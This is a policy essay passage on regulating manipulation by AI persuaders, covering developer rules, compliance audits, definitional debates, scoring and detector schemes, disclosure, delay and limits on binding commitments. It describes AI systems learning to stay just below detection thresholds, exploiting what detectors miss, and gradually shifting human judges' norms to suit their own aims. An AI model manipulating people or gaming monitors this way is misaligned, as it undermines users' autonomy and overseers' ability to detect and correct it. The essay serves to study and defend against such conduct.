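Two leading developers have published rules against manipulation. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. In the version online in June 2026, Anthropic says that Claude should by default never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, whatever the business deploying it instructs. Its examples are creating false urgency, exploiting emotions, making threats and using dishonest persuasion techniques. A business may restrict what Claude helps users with, but may not turn it against them.

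The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which the company revised that December, says OpenAI will not allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic life. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document the company's formal framework for how models should behave. An earlier edition also told models not to facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views, according to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

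Anthropic's rule fits the companion chatbot in case 4 better than OpenAI's does, because it applies to a single conversation and mentions exploiting emotions. OpenAI's rule is closer to the fears about lock-in, because it covers campaigns aimed at a whole society. Another Anthropic rule is the most relevant to the adviser in case 5. Under it, Claude should not follow a business's instructions if that means withholding information in a way that damages the user's interests. This would protect someone choosing a pension, but it is less clear what the rule requires when the user is choosing how to vote and people disagree about what is in his interests. Under the same document, Claude should also not volunteer opinions on contested political topics, which avoids part of the problem.

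Neither document defines manipulation precisely in these passages. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, and acknowledges that this makes behaviour less predictable and harder to evaluate. It also says clear rules make most sense where errors are so serious that predictability becomes critical. Manipulation before an irreversible political decision seems to be such a case.

When a company publishes its rules, outsiders can at least check whether its models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies, mainly by having a company's model judge its own answers against the company's rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old. The method would also miss any manipulation that the judging model didn't recognise,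 and a more persuasive model might produce more of it.

### Whether there is anything precise to forbid

Byrnes suspects that manipulation has no definition precise enough to restrain a very capable AI. In his account, people feel that nothing earlier causes their choices, and we say that someone has been manipulated when her action seems to originate in another person's will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we treat the result as Bob's doing.

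Every choice has earlier causes, including upbringing, hormones and things other people have said. The better an observer can predict someone, the harder it is to identify a point where the choice began with that person alone. Byrnes expects a very capable AI to predict people well and to replace its inaccurate ideas with accurate ones. An AI that had learned not to manipulate people in the ordinary human sense might then no longer be able to use that idea to distinguish manipulation from other influence.

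He adds that people call an influence "counsel" if they approve of it and "manipulation" if they don't. Humans who get good at influencing others usually use the skill freely and think of it as inspiration or leadership. An AI could do the same and sincerely report that it never manipulated anybody.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that a precise idea of non-manipulation probably exists. A general intelligence solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones, and Wentworth imagines a separate part of the system working on each. One part could often do its own job better by taking over another and redirecting it. If that happened all the time, the system could not solve anything complicated. So any capable AI must have some way of stopping its parts from manipulating one another, and different AI systems may well arrive at the same solution. Wentworth admitted that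 his argument doesn't show what the solution looks like.

Byrnes answered that human minds don't divide up so neatly. Someone in a hurry to dry a wool sweater won't shrink it in a hot dryer, because she still remembers that she wants to look nice that evening. Wentworth pointed out that people do get absorbed in a small task and forget what it was for. Byrnes replied that they usually notice the failure later and learn from it.

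Even if Wentworth is right, his solution might not help much with deliberation. The parts of an AI have assigned tasks, so leaving each other alone means not interfering with those tasks. But people who are deliberating have not yet settled what they want, so a rule that protected their current aims from all interference would also block good arguments.

Byrnes's argument is a bigger problem for building an AI that wants not to manipulate than for enforcing rules from outside. He is writing about hypothetical systems with motives modelled on the human brain, and he declines to comment on language models. A regulator can also forbid an AI to pose as a human, or to hide who pays for it, without a theory of where choices begin. But his argument suggests that no list of such prohibitions will completely define manipulation.

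### A list in place of a definition

Some philosophers never expected a complete definition of manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in the 1990s that manipulativeness has several typical features, with no fixed rule about which or how many must be present. Shlomo Cohen also thinks the concept has no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill and Sophie Gibert have suggested in different ways that we can work out what is wrong with a particular influence without first finding a feature common to all manipulation.

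A regulator could apply this approach by scoring conversations. It might add points for a hidden sponsor, a lonely or dependent listener, an omitted fact that would hurt the speaker's case, renewed pressure after a refusal, and a decision that would be hard to reverse. The companion chatbot and the adviser would both score highly, for different reasons, while a friend's open argument would score close to zero. The regulator could also use the list to explain its decision to a court more fully than it could with a single word like "manipulative".

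But any such score needs a threshold, and a system trained to persuade would learn to stay just below it. If a conversation breaks the rule at ten points, the system would learn the most persuasive way to score nine. Keeping the scoring weights secret would make this harder, but then honest operators could not tell whether they were obeying the law.

It would be safer to use the score to decide whom to investigate. A high score could trigger an audit that varied the facts and the owner's interest, and auditors could also pick a few low-scoring systems at random. Operators could then know the list without knowing exactly what would trigger an audit. A few features, such as a false human identity, are bad enough and clear enough to forbid regardless of the total score.

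### Learning what the detector misses

Any fixed test has a related problem if developers use it to choose between systems or messages. Suppose an AI could send 10,000 different messages, of which 2,000 are manipulative. A detector catches 95% of the manipulative ones and never flags an honest one. That leaves 8,000 honest messages and 100 manipulative ones, so a message picked at random from those that pass has only about a 1% chance of being manipulative. But if the developer instead sends whichever message persuades best, and the most persuasive ones are among the 100, users could receive only manipulative messages from a system that passes every inspection.

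This can happen without anyone intending it. Training would favour persuasive messages that the detector missed, because they would go unpunished. Williams and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale when filtering out harmful conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

Inspectors should therefore withhold at least one good detector from developers. That isn't enough if a company can resubmit its system after every failure, because it learns a little from each result about what the detector looks for. A regulator could limit attempts, change detectors between them, and make the company explain what it had altered. Tarsney would go further by giving the monitor full information about the system it watches, while giving that system as little information as possible about the monitor. But secrecy doesn't help inspectors find a manipulative method that every available detector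 misses.

Detectors also depend on human judgement. Akbulut and colleagues checked theirs against 5,401 judgements, mostly from crowdworkers, and future detectors will presumably need human judges too. Byrnes worries that an AI with its own aims could gradually shift social norms to suit those aims while respecting the norms at every step. The judges would then sincerely approve of things that would have shocked earlier judges.

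A regulator could look for such drift by keeping old transcripts and verdicts and asking each new panel to judge some of them again. If panels began to accept pleas like the companion chatbot's after rejecting them for ten years, somebody should find out why. Comparing verdicts can't show whether the change is a mistake or an improvement, and people have often been right to abandon their predecessors' standards. But the comparison could at least lead to an open debate before the new standard took effect, preferably one in which the AI companies that would benefit did not supply the judges' advisers.

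### Disclosure and independent context

Some safeguards need much less agreement about what manipulation is. Tarsney proposes requiring anyone who publishes AI-generated content to disclose the exact model version, the prompt, and the full unedited output. People could use the version to connect misleading statements from the same model, the prompt to see whether somebody had asked for a misleading message, and the original output to see whether a campaign had quoted a careful answer selectively.

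A reader could get all this by scanning a code. It is difficult to hide so much information in a short text so that nobody can remove it, so Tarsney thinks it is more practical for companies to keep records of what their models produce. This would work reasonably well if only a few companies ran the capable models, since they could cut off customers who broke the rules. It would work much less well for models that anyone can download and run.

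Disclosure would expose the adviser in case 5 if its owner had written the desired conclusion into the prompt, but not if the owner had instilled it through training, so Tarsney's rule would need to cover training as well. Users' prompts can also be very private, so in personal conversations it would be better for users to see the operator's instructions and for nobody else to see the users' prompts.

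Tarsney wants independent AI systems to supply the context attached to AI-generated statements. Developers could train these systems by rewarding comments that brought people closer to the conclusions others had reached after long inquiry. This training would be expensive, but it might be needed only once for each generation of AI. A regulator could run the systems and pay for them with a tax on the companies they monitor, or a charity could offer them as browser extensions. Tarsney would make them compulsory only with strong evidence that their training was politically neutral, such as evidence that the human feedback came from a random sample of the public.

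He thinks such systems might withstand more capable persuaders because it is usually easier to lead people towards their considered view than away from it. A misleading speaker has to work against what the audience would naturally conclude from the evidence and keep false statements consistent with each other. Most scams fool only a small fraction of their targets, and brilliant people often fail to persuade. Plato did not get Syracuse to adopt his ideal constitution, and Einstein did not get the world to give up nuclear weapons.

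Later evidence gives this argument only limited support. Costello and colleagues found that, on average, GPT-4o could promote conspiracy theories about as well as it could debunk them. A persuader that uses only selected true facts also has no lies to keep consistent. Plato had one court to persuade and few chances to try again, whereas an AI could hold millions of conversations and learn from each. Tarsney himself warns that a dangerous AI might need to succeed only once or twice. The independent system would still help, because it could supply the facts the adviser left out without having to prove that the omission was manipulative.

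### Separate advisers, delay and limits on commitment

A society could also separate the jobs that make an AI adviser powerful. The system that designs a new constitution need not be the one that explains it to voters, and neither should belong to a company that would gain from the result. Like independent advice in undue-influence cases, a second AI's opinion would help but not settle the matter, because leading models tend to influence people in similar ways. An auditor could test how independent two advisers were by asking both of them questions with known answers and checking whether they made the same mistakes.

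The evidence for delay is better. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on attitudes had faded within five to ten months. A country could require two votes at least six months apart before making part of its constitution permanent. The rule would apply to both honest and dishonest campaigns, so nobody would have to tell them apart. Supporters could make a good case for the change again before the second vote.

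But the fading occurred after a single conversation. If people kept consulting the same assistant every morning, six months would give it more time to persuade them. The waiting period would therefore have to include some break from private persuasion on that subject, or at least regular contact with the other side. Delay also does harm when a decision is urgent, and a persuader would have an incentive to exaggerate the urgency. A measure that expired automatically would usually deal with a real emergency without making anything permanent.

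Limits on binding commitments reduce what anyone can gain by manipulating people. Christiano was inclined to restrict some commitments, and Forethought suggested capping the stakes of early agreements. A constitution could similarly require a new vote every 20 years on any commitment that binds later generations. A persuader that won the first vote would then have to win again among people who had seen the results. The rule would need exceptions to allow some good commitments, such as a permanent ban on slavery, but a skilful persuader would try to present its own proposal as an exception.

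Such a limit must also be hard to repeal, or a persuader could campaign against it first and make its real proposal afterwards. Protection against lock-in therefore requires some lock-in, ideally only enough to keep the question open. Even with the limit in place, people can lose the ability to reverse a decision without agreeing to anything permanent. If a country let one company's AI run its courts, schools and tax system for 20 years, its citizens could still vote to end the arrangement, but there might be nobody left who knew how to do the work.
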